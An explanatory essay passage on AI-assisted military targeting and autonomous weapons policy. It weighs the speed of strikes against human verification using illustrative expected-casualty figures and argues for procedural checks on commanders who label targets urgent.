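Military planners object that checks take time and that people also die when decisions are slow. A missile launcher may fire at a city while analysts study photographs, and soldiers under attack may die waiting for support. The revised targeting doctrine argues that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' own AI may leave the United States little choice. Jamming is another reason to delegate. Many drones in the war in Ukraine use AI to control the last 500 metres of their approach, according to Mother Jones, though a person can still choose the target.

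On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a Pentagon project meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and other "fires" by the 2028 financial year.

The argument is right about some targets. Suppose a targeting cell is 90 percent sure that it has found a missile launcher. If it is right and doesn't attack, the launcher will kill four people on average. If it is wrong and attacks, the strike will kill six civilians. Attacking immediately saves 3.6 lives on average and kills 0.6 civilians, a net gain of 3 lives. A ten-minute check would catch four-fifths of the errors, but half of the real launchers would fire before it was finished. Waiting for the check would save 1.8 lives on average and kill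 0.12 civilians, a net gain of about 1.7, so attacking at once is better.

If the target is instead a building that threatens nobody that day, and the chance of error is still 10 percent, delay does almost no harm and the check prevents 0.48 civilian deaths on average. Over 1,000 such targets, it would prevent about 480 deaths and take 167 hours of reviewers' time, which 21 people could provide in one eight-hour shift.

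These figures are invented, and the law doesn't let a commander settle doubts about a target only by comparing expected deaths. But they show why the argument for acting quickly against launchers doesn't justify rushing a decision about a school. If software prepares a target file in minutes instead of hours, a command can use some of the saved time for verification, or use all of it for more targets. Feldstein pointed out that AI can also help to verify intelligence and detect changes in images.

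Sometimes a person needs only seconds to decide whether to fire. The September hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. One case that ended well can't show that human judgment is generally better, and another soldier might have fired. But Ellison could see the man himself, while an analyst in a targeting cell may see only a label and a score.

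A command could allow quick approval for targets that are about to attack or disappear, and require a full check for everything else. But commanders in a hurry would be tempted to call every target urgent. The counter-drone memorandum requires officials to explain in writing when they refuse a request to use a weapon, which makes refusing more trouble than agreeing. Requiring a written reason from anyone who skips a check would instead encourage commanders to be careful. Investigators could also count how many of the targets labeled urgent were buildings, which cannot move away.
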